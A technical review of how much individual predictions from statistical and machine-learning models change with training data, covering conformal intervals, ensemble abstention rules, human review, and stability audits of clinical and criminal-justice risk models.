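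The jackknife+ takes n training runs. If that is too many, the auditor can leave out one group of records at a time, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most √(2/n), or 2 percentage points for 5,000 records. Lee and colleagues' hierarchical version handles clustered data, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. A related method, split conformal prediction, needs only one training run. It trains the model on part of the data, measures the errors on the rest, and usually adds the same margin to every prediction. It guarantees coverage of 1 − α, but the model is trained on fewer records.

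All these guarantees apply to the recorded outcome. If the lender's software wrongly marks loans as defaults, the intervals will cover the recorded outcomes, errors included, just as reliably.

### Why the guarantee is an average

The probability in the theorem is an average over people and training sets. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This can happen if the under-25s make up 5 per cent of patients and the predictions for everyone else are right, so the 95 per cent figure would be of no use to a 24-year-old patient.

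Without assumptions about the population, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual. When features such as blood pressure vary continuously, nobody in the training data has exactly the same features as a new patient, so the data can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at exactly that patient's values. A method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage for every patient in every possible population has to allow for such a change, and earlier work showed that its intervals must have infinite expected length for almost every patient with continuous features.

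Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: 95 per cent coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An auditor can meet it crudely by using intervals that cover 99.5 per cent of people overall. Even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the population, the intervals would miss only 5 per cent of that tenth. But such intervals are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can meet the guarantee with substantially narrower ones.

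Weaker guarantees are possible. The auditor can name a limited set of subgroups in advance, such as patients similar to the one concerned, and check coverage in those. If the data contain several outcomes for each person, Lee and colleagues' method can limit the average squared miss rate, which penalises a method that fails a few people very often. Its intervals become much wider when the model fits badly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other weaker guarantees, some of which add assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

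For decisions with a yes-or-no outcome, even the average guarantee has little value. If 40 per cent of a group default, a set that contains the outcome 90 per cent of the time usually has to include both "repays" and "defaults". An auditor would rather have an interval for the probability of default. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that such an interval can't be short if it must be valid for every population, even if only on average over people. If everyone's chance of default were 40 per cent, a 90 per cent interval would need an expected length of at least 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.4) = 0.875, however many records the lender had.

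The theorem applies when no two people share exactly the same features. It doesn't apply to the lender's matching borrowers, so 5,000 records of such borrowers with a 40 per cent chance of default give a short interval, about 0.386 to 0.414. With realistic features, the auditor can get a short interval only by assuming that similar people have similar risks. If that assumption is wrong, the interval may not contain the person's true risk.

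### How well instability predicts error

Theory doesn't guarantee that an unstable prediction is more likely to be wrong, so evidence for a link has to come from experiments. Decisions are least stable near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, people near it also have the least predictable outcomes, so instability will appear to predict error even if it adds no information beyond the score. Now suppose a lender approves only scores of 0.90 or more. Models trained on different samples will disagree about applicants whose true chance of repaying is 0.90, though approving them is a mistake only one time in ten. The models will consistently refuse applicants with a chance of 0.60, most of whom would have repaid. A researcher can test whether instability adds information by comparing people with the same score.

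Schulam and Saria's instability score worked far better on some data sets than on others, but it usually beat a measure of how many similar training cases surround a person. Such density measures, however, can flag people from a group missing from the training data, which the instability score often fails to do. Shahbazi and Asudeh combine density with disagreement. They find a person's nearest neighbours in the data and calculate a "distrust" score from how far away those neighbours are and how much their outcomes differ. Across several types of model and task, predictions with higher scores were more often wrong. The scores depend on the data set and not on the model, so they can't show whether a particular learning procedure is unstable. They also can't detect a labelling error that all the neighbours share.

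*RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) likewise checks whether a case resembles the training data and whether the model performs well on similar cases. On synthetic data, it identified unreliable predictions better than the alternatives tested. In patients with multiple sclerosis, the predictions it marked as reliable were more accurate, but the reliable label was also associated with patients' sex and place of residence. A hospital that trusted only those predictions could serve some groups of patients better than others.

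The best evidence that instability carries information about the size of errors comes from Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*. Their method turns bootstrap disagreement into prediction intervals:

1. Train several types of model and keep the most accurate, at most three.
2. Retrain these on 1,000 bootstrap samples.
3. For each training example, take the predictions of the models that did not see it and form an interval from their spread.
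4. Find the single factor by which all these intervals have to be stretched so that 90 per cent contain the true outcome.
5. Stretch the interval for each new person by the same factor.

On 17 data sets with numerical outcomes, PCS-UQ and the conformal methods all reached 90 per cent coverage. PCS-UQ's intervals were on average 24 per cent narrower than those of the best split conformal method and 22 per cent narrower than those of a conformal method that adjusts its margins to each case. Agarwal and colleagues gave the conformal methods an advantage in this comparison by picking the versions that had done best on the test data.

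On house prices in Miami, PCS-UQ also reached its coverage target for both smaller and larger houses. When Agarwal and colleagues added a constant margin instead of stretching the intervals, coverage fell short for houses above 2,850 square feet. Stretching works better only if the bootstrap models disagree more where errors are larger, so they must have done so here. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over people, and it applies only to a modified version of PCS-UQ that sets aside data to find the stretching factor.

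Agarwal and colleagues think their prediction sets are often unsuitable for yes-or-no outcomes, which limits their use in loan or bail decisions. For image classifiers, retraining on 100 bootstrap samples took 100 to 500 minutes, so they also tried a shortcut that trains one network and randomly disturbs its internal values. The shortcut took three to five minutes and still produced smaller prediction sets than the conformal methods. But it never changes the training data, so it can't replace the bootstrap in an audit.

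## Acting on an unstable prediction: ensembles, abstention and human review

An operator who finds that a decision is unstable can put it to a vote of many models, which takes more computing. The operator can also *abstain* by withholding the automatic decision. The case then usually goes to a person, which takes staff time.

### Letting many models vote

In *bagging*, an ensemble method that Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, each model trains on its own bootstrap sample and the ensemble returns the majority prediction. If 30 per cent of a lender's possible models would refuse an applicant, two models picked at random agree only 58 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of 101 models will almost always approve the applicant.

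A majority vote settles a close case without making it any clearer. If 45 per cent of possible models would refuse someone, enlarging the ensemble from 101 to 1,001 models cuts the chance of a refusal from about 16 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The larger ensemble looks almost perfectly consistent, even though nearly half its members disagree with the result. Cooper and colleagues argue that a simple majority rule builds the arbitrariness into the vote, and give the example of a 51 to 50 vote that two more models could overturn.

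Bagging also can't remove the effect of having one particular training file. The lender's original score is an average, so averaging it over many bootstrap samples gives almost exactly 0.62 again. If the file had contained 29 repaid loans instead of 31, both the single model and the bagged model would have refused the applicant. Two lenders with different files of 50 borrowers would disagree about as often with bagging as without it. Averaging over random seeds can keep reducing the effect of the seed, because the operator can always train with more seeds. Bagging is most useful for models such as decision trees, whose predictions can change sharply when a few records change.

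### Abstaining below a threshold

Cooper and colleagues require more than a majority. Their algorithm has a threshold κ, between 0.5 and 1, and works as follows:

1. Draw B bootstrap samples from the training data and train a model on each.
2. Collect the B decisions for the person and calculate their self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree.
3. If self-consistency is at least κ, return the majority decision.
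4. Otherwise, abstain.

Cooper and colleagues set κ = 0.75 in their experiments, which means that at least 87 of 101 models have to agree. They call this method *simple ensembling*. In *super ensembling*, each of the 101 models is itself a bagged ensemble of 51 models. The algorithm takes the majority prediction from each ensemble, then checks whether enough of those 101 predictions agree. This uses 5,151 models, but it still ran in under an hour on the standard fairness data sets.

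On Old Adult, the census data for predicting high incomes, single random forests were wrong about 17 per cent of the time. Simple ensembling was wrong on 8 per cent of the cases it decided, and super ensembling on 14 per cent. The error rate was close to 40 per cent on the cases where the simple ensemble abstained.

| Old Adult, random forests | Single models | Simple | Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: abstentions | none | 11.2% | 2.0% |
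| Men: abstentions | none | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Women: error among decided cases | 9.0% | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Men: error among decided cases | 21.2% | 10.7% | 17.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases, so the total number of wrong decisions depends on who decides those. Reviewers improve on the automatic decision only if they are wrong in fewer than about 40 per cent of these cases. If they are wrong in 25 per cent, every 100 reviews prevent about 15 wrong decisions, which is worthwhile if preventing one wrong decision justifies about seven reviews.

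Under simple ensembling, men were two and a half times as likely as women to have the model abstain on their cases. Cooper and colleagues rarely found such large differences on other data. They argue that abstaining unevenly is better than making less accurate and more arbitrary decisions about one group. Their argument assumes that review is a reasonable alternative. If review takes weeks, or if the lender treats "no decision" as a refusal, the higher abstention rate itself puts that group at a disadvantage.

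Abstention can also remove nearly all refusals from the automatic system. On a German credit data set, simple ensembles of decision trees abstained on 65 per cent of cases. Among the remaining cases, they rated 99.6 per cent of women and 97.7 per cent of men as good credit risks. A lender using this system would leave almost every possible refusal to its staff.

On COMPAS and Old Adult, super ensembling cut abstentions to roughly a fifth of their level under simple ensembling, for all three types of model. Voting alone could explain a cut of that size. Suppose 42 per cent of single models would refuse a person, which gives a self-consistency of 0.51. If 51 such models vote independently, the majority refuses only about 12 per cent of the time. Two such majorities agree with probability 0.78, which is enough to pass the threshold, although voting adds no information about the person. A low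 abstention rate under super ensembling therefore shows that the vote is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the underlying models agree.

### Whether unfairness fades with instability

Cooper and colleagues also report that on almost every benchmark they tested, groups have nearly equal error rates once the analyst accounts for variation between models, even without any method designed to make the models fairer. On COMPAS with logistic regression, the published gap in false positive rates between non-white and white defendants averaged 2.1 percentage points for single models, compared with 3.0 points with simple ensembling and 1.8 with super ensembling.

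These figures understate the gap. A false positive rate is normally the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend, and Cooper and colleagues define it this way. But in their tables the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, which happens only if both are shares of the whole group. The tables also list the share of each group that the models predicted would reoffend, so readers can calculate the ordinary rates.

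| Gap between groups on COMPAS, in percentage points | Single models | Simple | Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, as published | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| False positives, among people who did not reoffend | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| False negatives, as published | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| False negatives, among people who reoffended | 16 | 21 | 18 |

Among people who did not reoffend, single models wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of non-white defendants and 21 per cent of white defendants. Simple ensembling lowered these rates to 22 and 13 per cent but left the gap about as wide. On Old Adult, changing the denominator changes which group is worse off. The published false negative figures for single random forests are 11.6 per cent of all men and 5.3 per cent of all women, but among people who actually had high incomes, the forests missed about 37 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women.

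Cooper and colleagues' results support part of the claim. The gap in error rates between groups varied widely among individual models trained for the same task, so a study that compares only a few models can report a disparity that would disappear with another draw of the training data. But their results don't show that the average disparity disappears, and abstention made some gaps wider. With random forests on COMPAS, the gap between groups in the share predicted to reoffend grew from 13 percentage points for single models to 24 among the cases that the simple ensemble decided.

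### Abstaining by a statistical test

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test to decide when to abstain. The aim is to return the *mode prediction*, the one that the largest share of the learning procedure's possible models would make. Their selective ensemble counts the votes for the two leading predictions and calculates the probability of a split at least that lopsided if the two were equally common. If that probability is at most a chosen level α, the ensemble returns the majority prediction. Otherwise it abstains.

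Black and colleagues prove that, for any person, the chance that the ensemble returns a decision other than the mode is at most α. If two such ensembles each abstain on at most a share β of cases, they disagree on at most 2(α + β) of cases on average, counting cases where only one abstains as disagreements.

The test and the κ threshold require very different majorities once the ensemble is large.

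| Models trained | Votes needed by the test, α = 0.05 | Votes needed with κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | always abstains | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 8,536 |

With enough models, the test accepts a 51 to 49 split, because it checks only whether the operator has identified the majority. Cooper and colleagues object that a decision can be arbitrary even when the majority is reliably identified. The objection is sound if the operator wants to show that a decision had firm support. But the test is useful to an operator who mainly wants a retrained system to repeat its earlier decisions, and with only ten models it is as strict as the κ threshold.

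Selective ensembles of ten models never gave the same person conflicting decisions on seven benchmark data sets, and on most of the data sets they abstained in only 1 to 5 per cent of cases. The models differed only in their random seeds or in the removal of one training record. Either change is smaller than a bootstrap draw, so these low abstention rates don't contradict the much higher ones that Cooper and colleagues found.

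Black and colleagues also found that models can make the same decision while relying on different inputs. They examined *feature attributions*, which score how much each input, such as income, mattered to a prediction. On German Credit, similarly accurate models shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Averaged across data sets, ensembling roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on the main measures. A reviewer who relies on one model's explanation may therefore be weighing a reason that would have been different if the model had been trained with another random seed.

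### Needless reviews and missed errors

Models can agree on a wrong prediction, so an operator also needs to know how many errors a review rule catches. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* uses two rates. The *audit cost ratio* is the share of correct predictions that the rule sends to review, and the *audit risk ratio* is the share of wrong predictions that it fails to send.

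The rule reviews anyone whose consistency score falls below a threshold β. For a person with features x, the score is

|f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|,

where f̄ is the ensemble's average prediction, fₖ is the prediction of one of its models, and v is a slightly altered copy of the person's data. The score is therefore the distance from a decision threshold of one half, minus the typical effect of a small change in the inputs. If the average prediction is 0.80 and small changes move each model's prediction by 0.08 on average, the score is 0.30 − 0.08, or 0.22. (The paper's formula for the review decision has the inequality reversed, but its algorithm sends low scores to review.)

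In the paper's main example, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They kept 100 versions that differed only in random seed and whose error was within 3 percentage points of the best, then drew 500 random ensembles of each size from that pool. Without any review, an ensemble of all 100 models was wrong on about 17 per cent of sentence pairs. The researchers set β as high as they could while keeping the share of cases sent for review below the error rate plus 15 percentage points, or about a third of all cases.

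At that threshold, a single model failed to flag about 40 per cent of its errors, compared with about 25 per cent for ensembles of three and about 15 per cent for all 100 models. More than half of the improvement came from using three models instead of one, and adding models beyond about ten changed the results little.

Part of the improvement came from reviewing more cases. At the same threshold, larger ensembles also sent more correct predictions to review, probably because averaging pulls extreme predictions towards one half. A fairer comparison would give every ensemble the same number of reviews. The test set was also small. About 71 of its 408 sentence pairs were misclassified, so a miss rate of 15 per cent means about 11 missed errors.

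The consistency score tracked disagreement among the 100 models better than either the margin or the effect of altered inputs did alone, and it worked better when computed from five models than from one. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a small ensemble will rarely score a consistent case much lower than the full set would. But the bound is very loose. If every model's prediction is within 0.1 of the average, then at the tolerance of 0.01 used in the experiments, it would take about 3,000 models to bring just one of the bound's three error terms down to 5 per cent.

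These models differed only in their random seeds, so an auditor concerned about training data would need to repeat the tests with models trained on different samples. The researchers also assumed that reviewers always reach the right answer.

### Whether human review removes the arbitrariness

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's decisions depend on which of two similarly accurate models supplies the score. Their field experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, using the same features and method, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'.

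For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two models' scores, chosen at random and shown as a number from 1 to 10, and didn't know which model had produced it. The models had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on earlier applicants, but they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the applicants in the experiment. By choosing between them at random, Lee and colleagues could measure the effect of receiving the higher score without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

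Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model largely did not affect the officers' decisions. But the officers admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise the admission rate by about a quarter.

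The breakdown by size of disagreement also supports the conclusion less well than Lee and colleagues suggest. For applicants whom the first model rated higher, the table gives the effects the wrong sign, as the admission rates beside them show. When that model's score was three points higher, officers admitted 5.3 per cent of applicants if they saw the higher score and 1.6 per cent if they saw the lower one, but the table lists this as a negative effect. With the signs corrected, showing officers the higher score helped applicants in all four groups where the scores differed by two or three points. It appeared to hurt them in both groups where the scores differed by five, though those groups were much smaller.

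Lee and colleagues also checked applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, since officers admitted more of them. The published average effect for these applicants, −0.5 percentage points, has the wrong sign, and the corrected effect is about +0.5. The main estimate doesn't change because its sign was already right. The erratic pattern gives no clear evidence that officers followed the scores, but it doesn't rule out that some applicants gained from a lucky draw.

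The experiment can't show why the average effect was small. Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or used them but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and never used it as a cut-off, and the officers also read essays and recommendation letters. A loan officer who has ten minutes per case and sees a recommended decision may follow it much more closely. Lee and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Child-welfare workers were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong, but in another study human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

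The experiment also didn't measure whether two officers would have made the same decision about the same applicant. Passing unstable cases to people may replace disagreement among models with disagreement among reviewers. An operator can check this by giving a random sample of those cases to two reviewers, who work independently and don't see the ensemble's vote. The operator can then directly compare how often the reviewers agree with the models' average self-consistency. If the reviewers agree no more often than the models did, review may still reduce errors, but it hasn't made the decisions less arbitrary.

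## What audits of medical and criminal justice models have found

In medicine, statisticians want developers to find the unstable cases before doctors start using a prediction model. Such models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and a doctor may prescribe a drug if the risk is above a threshold.

### A stability check for clinical models

Riley and Collins recommend rebuilding the whole model on at least 200 bootstrap samples and using each version to predict the risk of every patient in the original data. Three summaries show how much the predictions vary:

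- The *prediction instability plot* shows each patient as a vertical column of points. The column's horizontal position is the risk from the original model, and the heights of the points are the risks from the bootstrap models. If the model were perfectly stable, every point would lie on the diagonal.
- The *mean absolute prediction error* (MAPE) is the average distance between a patient's bootstrap predictions and the original prediction. Despite the name, it doesn't measure distance from the patient's true risk, which nobody knows.
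- The *classification instability index* is the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model.

The index differs from the conflict ratio when most bootstrap models disagree with the original model. If 80 of 100 bootstrap models disagree with its decision for a patient, the index is 0.80 but the conflict ratio is 0.20, so the index shows that the patient received an unusual decision.

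Riley and Collins demonstrated the check on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in the early 1990s. About 7 per cent of its 40,830 patients died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven predictors had an average MAPE of 0.0027 when fitted to all the patients, and 0.03 when fitted to 300 chosen at random, of whom 21 died. For a patient whose risk was 0.5 according to the original 300-patient model, the bootstrap models gave risks from 0.1 to 0.8.

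A model can score well on AUC, the usual measure of performance, even if its predictions for individual patients would change greatly with different training data. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) compared a model fitted to a full dataset with a similar model fitted to only 500 of its patients. The model fitted to 500 patients had an AUC of 0.82, slightly better than the full-data model's 0.80. But for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2, its bootstrap predictions ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the full-data model.

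The developer's choices also affect how stable the predictions are. With 752 patients, Riley and Collins found an average MAPE of 0.047 for a random forest with the software's default settings. Limiting the depth of the trees cut this to 0.019, the same as for a penalised logistic regression. When they then held back 300 patients to correct the forest's calibration, the average rose to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients remained for training.

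The check is harder to interpret for flexible models because it uses predictions for the patients who supplied the training data. A forest of deep trees fits its training cases so closely that a patient's predicted risk can jump depending on whether a bootstrap sample includes their record, which can't happen to a new patient.

Some developers now report the check for new models. *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth* (2025) gives a bootstrap range of 0.22 to 0.41 for a child with a predicted risk of 0.3. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026), which uses a different research cohort, gives a range of 0.10 to 0.30 for a child with a predicted risk of 0.2. Both ranges lie above the models' high-risk threshold of 0.08, so neither child's classification would change. Children who score close to 0.08 are more likely to be reclassified.

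### Sample size and one patient's risk

A bootstrap treats the training set as if it were the population. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) had enough UK primary care records to avoid this. In *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, they treated nearly 1.9 million women as the population, drew 1,000 samples of each size they tested, and fitted a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk to each sample. They did the same for men, whose predicted risks were slightly more stable.

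The table groups patients by the risk predicted by a model fitted to the whole population. The ranges, in percentage points, run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a woman's 1,000 predictions, and each figure is the median for the group. The last column shows how often a model predicted a risk below 10 per cent, the UK threshold for offering statins, for a patient in the 14–15 per cent group.

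| Sample size | Range at 9–10% risk | Range at 14–15% risk | 14–15% patients put below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 14.4 | 21.9 | 27% |
| 2,954 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | under 0.01% |

The ranges shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving a range takes about four times as many patients. The smallest sample is the minimum that a published formula recommends to limit overfitting, so a developer could follow the formula and still produce a model that changes the treatment decision for about one in four patients in the 14–15 per cent group.

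Pate and colleagues built simplified models to resemble those in use but did not test any deployed score. No cardiovascular score in use comes from a sample as small as 1,434, but several come from about 10,000 or fewer patients of each sex. The US pooled cohort equations used data from 9,098 white women but only 2,641 African-American women, so scores for African-American women may be much less stable. QRISK3, the score recommended in England, used data from almost eight million patients.

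The real instability at each sample size is probably higher than the table shows. More than 60 per cent of the women's cholesterol ratios were missing, and Pate and colleagues filled in the missing values once, using the full data, before drawing any samples. A developer with 10,000 patients would have to estimate them from those patients alone, which would add variation.

More data also can't eliminate disagreement between models' predictions that comes from modelling choices or differences between hospitals. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) studied models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used research data from three hospitals, created larger samples with synthetic records, and tested every model on the same 100 real patients.

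With one fixed modelling approach, increasing the sample from 400 to 10,000 patients cut the average 95 per cent range of a patient's predicted risk from 0.22 to 0.04. Barreñada and colleagues then trained models on 100 samples for each of 594 combinations of 33 modelling approaches, six ways of measuring or completing the data, and the three hospitals, giving 59,400 models at each sample size. With 10,000 patients per sample, the average range was still 0.39. As the sample grew, the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient fell only from 12 to 11 per cent, although the models' average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93.

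These figures depend on which alternatives the researchers included, because they gave all 594 combinations equal weight. A hospital with good reasons to use its own definitions and patients has less need to worry about models built on different ones. But it can't assume that a narrow bootstrap range covers all the uncertainty about a patient's risk.

### Wide ranges and changed decisions

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared logistic regression with neural networks that performed about equally well overall. They trained each model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on the same sample with different random seeds. For each patient, they measured the 95 per cent range of predicted risks and the share of model pairs whose decisions differed, which is one minus self-consistency.

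In simulated data with 500 training records, predictions for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 had an average range of 0.26 across logistic regression models trained on different data. The range was 0.39 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.49 for networks with two. Changing only the seed gave the networks ranges of 0.11 and 0.14, little more than a quarter as wide. These results don't support Miller and Blume's description of the seed's effect as comparable to that of new training data.

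On GUSTO-I, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Much of that variation would not change a decision, because the treatment threshold was only 7 per cent. It would still matter if the doctor used the predicted risk itself, for instance to explain the patient's chances to the family.

### Penalising instability during training

A developer who finds unstable predictions can average many models, but then has no single model to explain. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, instead train one network to stay close to the predictions of many bootstrap models. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train the final network on the original data to minimise

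L(θ) + (λ/N) Σᵢ averageᵦ |log fᵦ(xᵢ) − log f(xᵢ)|,

where L is the ordinary loss, N is the number of patients, f(xᵢ) is the final network's risk for patient i, and fᵦ(xᵢ) is the risk from bootstrap network b. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure takes about as much computing as an ensemble of 200 networks.

Matijevic and Yau tested the method on simulated data and three research data sets: GUSTO-I, Framingham (a long-running study of heart disease), and SUPPORT (a study of seriously ill hospital patients). The table shows the average distance between a model's predictions and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks.

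| Data set | Records | Ordinary network | Penalised network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 29% |
| GUSTO-I | 40,830 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 68% |
| Framingham | 4,434 | 0.088 | 0.057 | 35% |
| SUPPORT | 9,103 | 0.092 | 0.071 | 23% |

The AUC hardly changed, so the penalised networks ranked patients about as well as before. Matijevic and Yau did not report calibration, which the AUC doesn't measure because it depends only on the ranking. The penalty could well affect calibration, since it pulls each predicted risk towards the median of the bootstrap predictions. If a few of those predictions are much higher than the rest, the median is below the average, and the final network may understate the risk.

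The reductions are also weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because the penalty trains the network to be close to the bootstrap predictions and the test measures how close it is to their median. To find out whether a patient's predicted risk would change less under new data, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure on many samples and compare the final networks.

Another result suggests that the ordinary networks were an unusual baseline. Matijevic and Yau counted how often the deviation of a network's prediction from the bootstrap median was among the most extreme 5 per cent. If the ordinary network differed from the bootstrap networks only through chance in the data, this should happen for about 5 per cent of patients on average. It happened for 6 per cent of patients in the simulation, but for 87 per cent on GUSTO-I and more than half on the other two data sets.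 A systematic difference between the ordinary and bootstrap networks probably explains part of the gap that the penalty closed.

### Whether calibration matters more

One objection to all these checks is that a patient needs a well-calibrated risk estimate more than a reproducible one. If 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.2 die, a doctor can rely on that score, even if a model trained on another sample would have given the patient a different one. Barreñada and colleagues partly agree, holding that benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally useful model would recommend a different treatment for the same person.

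Stability alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every GUSTO-I patient a risk of 7 per cent would be very stable, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell which patients were in most danger. It would also be calibrated on average, so that kind of calibration isn't enough either.

Unstable models are often badly calibrated, so a developer who cares only about calibration still has a reason to check stability, at least until a large independent test can measure calibration directly. Models trained on different small samples get the risks wrong in different ways, and the developer has only one of these models. In simulations, Riley and Collins found that calibration on new patients varied widely between models trained on 100 people and much less between models trained on larger samples.

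Much of the instability also remains among models with good average calibration. Pate and colleagues repeated their analysis for samples of 10,000 women using only the third of models with the best average calibration. The ranges of individual risks narrowed by just 8 to 9 per cent.

Measuring instability can change the best estimate of a patient's risk. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5 per cent. The fitted model put his risk at 5.1 per cent, but the average across bootstrap models was 4.7 per cent. They argue that the average is the better guide because it accounts for uncertainty in the model, so the man should not have the biopsy. The choice between the two estimates will matter mostly for people whose risk is very close to a threshold.

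Some patients want to know how uncertain a prediction is. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant's estimate of a 70 per cent chance of survival. The member said that knowing how uncertain that figure was might have led to changes in treatment. But Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient about the uncertainty, since it can confuse or worry people.

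Developers should first make sure their models are well calibrated, because a range around badly calibrated predictions is of little use. They should then use stability to choose between models that are otherwise about equally good. A hospital would need a strong reason to prefer a neural network to a logistic regression that was just as accurate and well calibrated but gave patients more stable risk estimates.

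### Comparable models of reoffending

Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Staff consider its risk levels when they advise on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo obtained records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each person. The outcome was whether the person returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release.

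The researchers used the deployed model's features and the prison records to build new scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor, but did not measure the stability of the deployed model itself. They required every factor to raise the score or leave it unchanged, so that progress in rehabilitation could never count against a prisoner. Starting from ten random seeds, they searched first for accurate models, then for models with nearly the same accuracy but smaller differences in error rates between groups. This produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

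Two models chosen at random from the 78 agreed about a person 91 per cent of the time on average. Singh and Castillo compared this with the lowest agreement that the models' error rates would allow. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs disagree. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, which gives the bound

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2],

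where μ is K times the average error rate and δ is the fractional part of μ. The models from the first search were wrong about 35 per cent of the time. If the final 78 had the same error rate, the bound would be about 54 per cent.

Agreement above the worst case is unsurprising. Models that made their mistakes independently would also agree about 54 per cent of the time, and models trained on the same records rarely make independent mistakes. The 91 per cent figure is more informative because it shows that the models mostly made mistakes about the same people.

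The models' predictions agreed even though their scoring rules were very different. One reason may be that many risk factors occur together. If people with criminal friends also tend to have no plans for work, one model can give points for the first factor and another for the second, and their totals will be similar. Riley and Collins say the same about medical models with highly correlated predictors.

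All 78 models agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, and most of the other 30 per cent scored close to the threshold. Two models agreed 91 per cent of the time on average across everyone, so they must have agreed only about 70 per cent of the time about this 30 per cent. That is equivalent to the models splitting roughly 82 to 18 on each person in the group.

This result also doesn't show how the decisions would change with different training data. All 78 models used the same records and differed only in where the search began and which solutions it kept. In the COMPAS experiments, models retrained on resampled data disagreed much more, especially random forests. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have limited the disagreement between their models. They leave open whether a model outside the 78 could meet the same requirements and reverse a particular person's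 prediction.

For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose classifying a person as low risk if any of the models does. Compared with the models from the first search, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders marked as high risk from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders marked as low risk from 17 to 31 per cent. They defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

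Some of the policy's success comes from the training data. About 55 per cent of the people in it had reoffended, compared with 29 per cent in the test set, because for recent years the researchers could identify only those who had already returned to prison. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and the policy partly corrects this by taking the lowest score. It might work less well with models that were already calibrated.

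### The record on systems in use

Singh and Castillo found that the deployed RisCanvi model missed 84 per cent of the people in the test set who reoffended. An outside audit in 2024 had also reported a high rate of missed reoffenders, and different false positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners. None of these results shows how much a prisoner's score would change if the authorities retrained the model on another sample.

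Singh and Castillo observe that much of the research on multiplicity doesn't engage with real-world settings. In their credit experiments, for example, Cooper, Black, Meyer and their colleagues trained new models on existing data sets instead of retraining a lender's own model. The college admissions experiment took place during a real admissions cycle, but the researchers compared two models they had trained themselves. These studies don't measure how often a deployed credit, hiring or welfare system would reverse its decision about an applicant if it were trained on different data.

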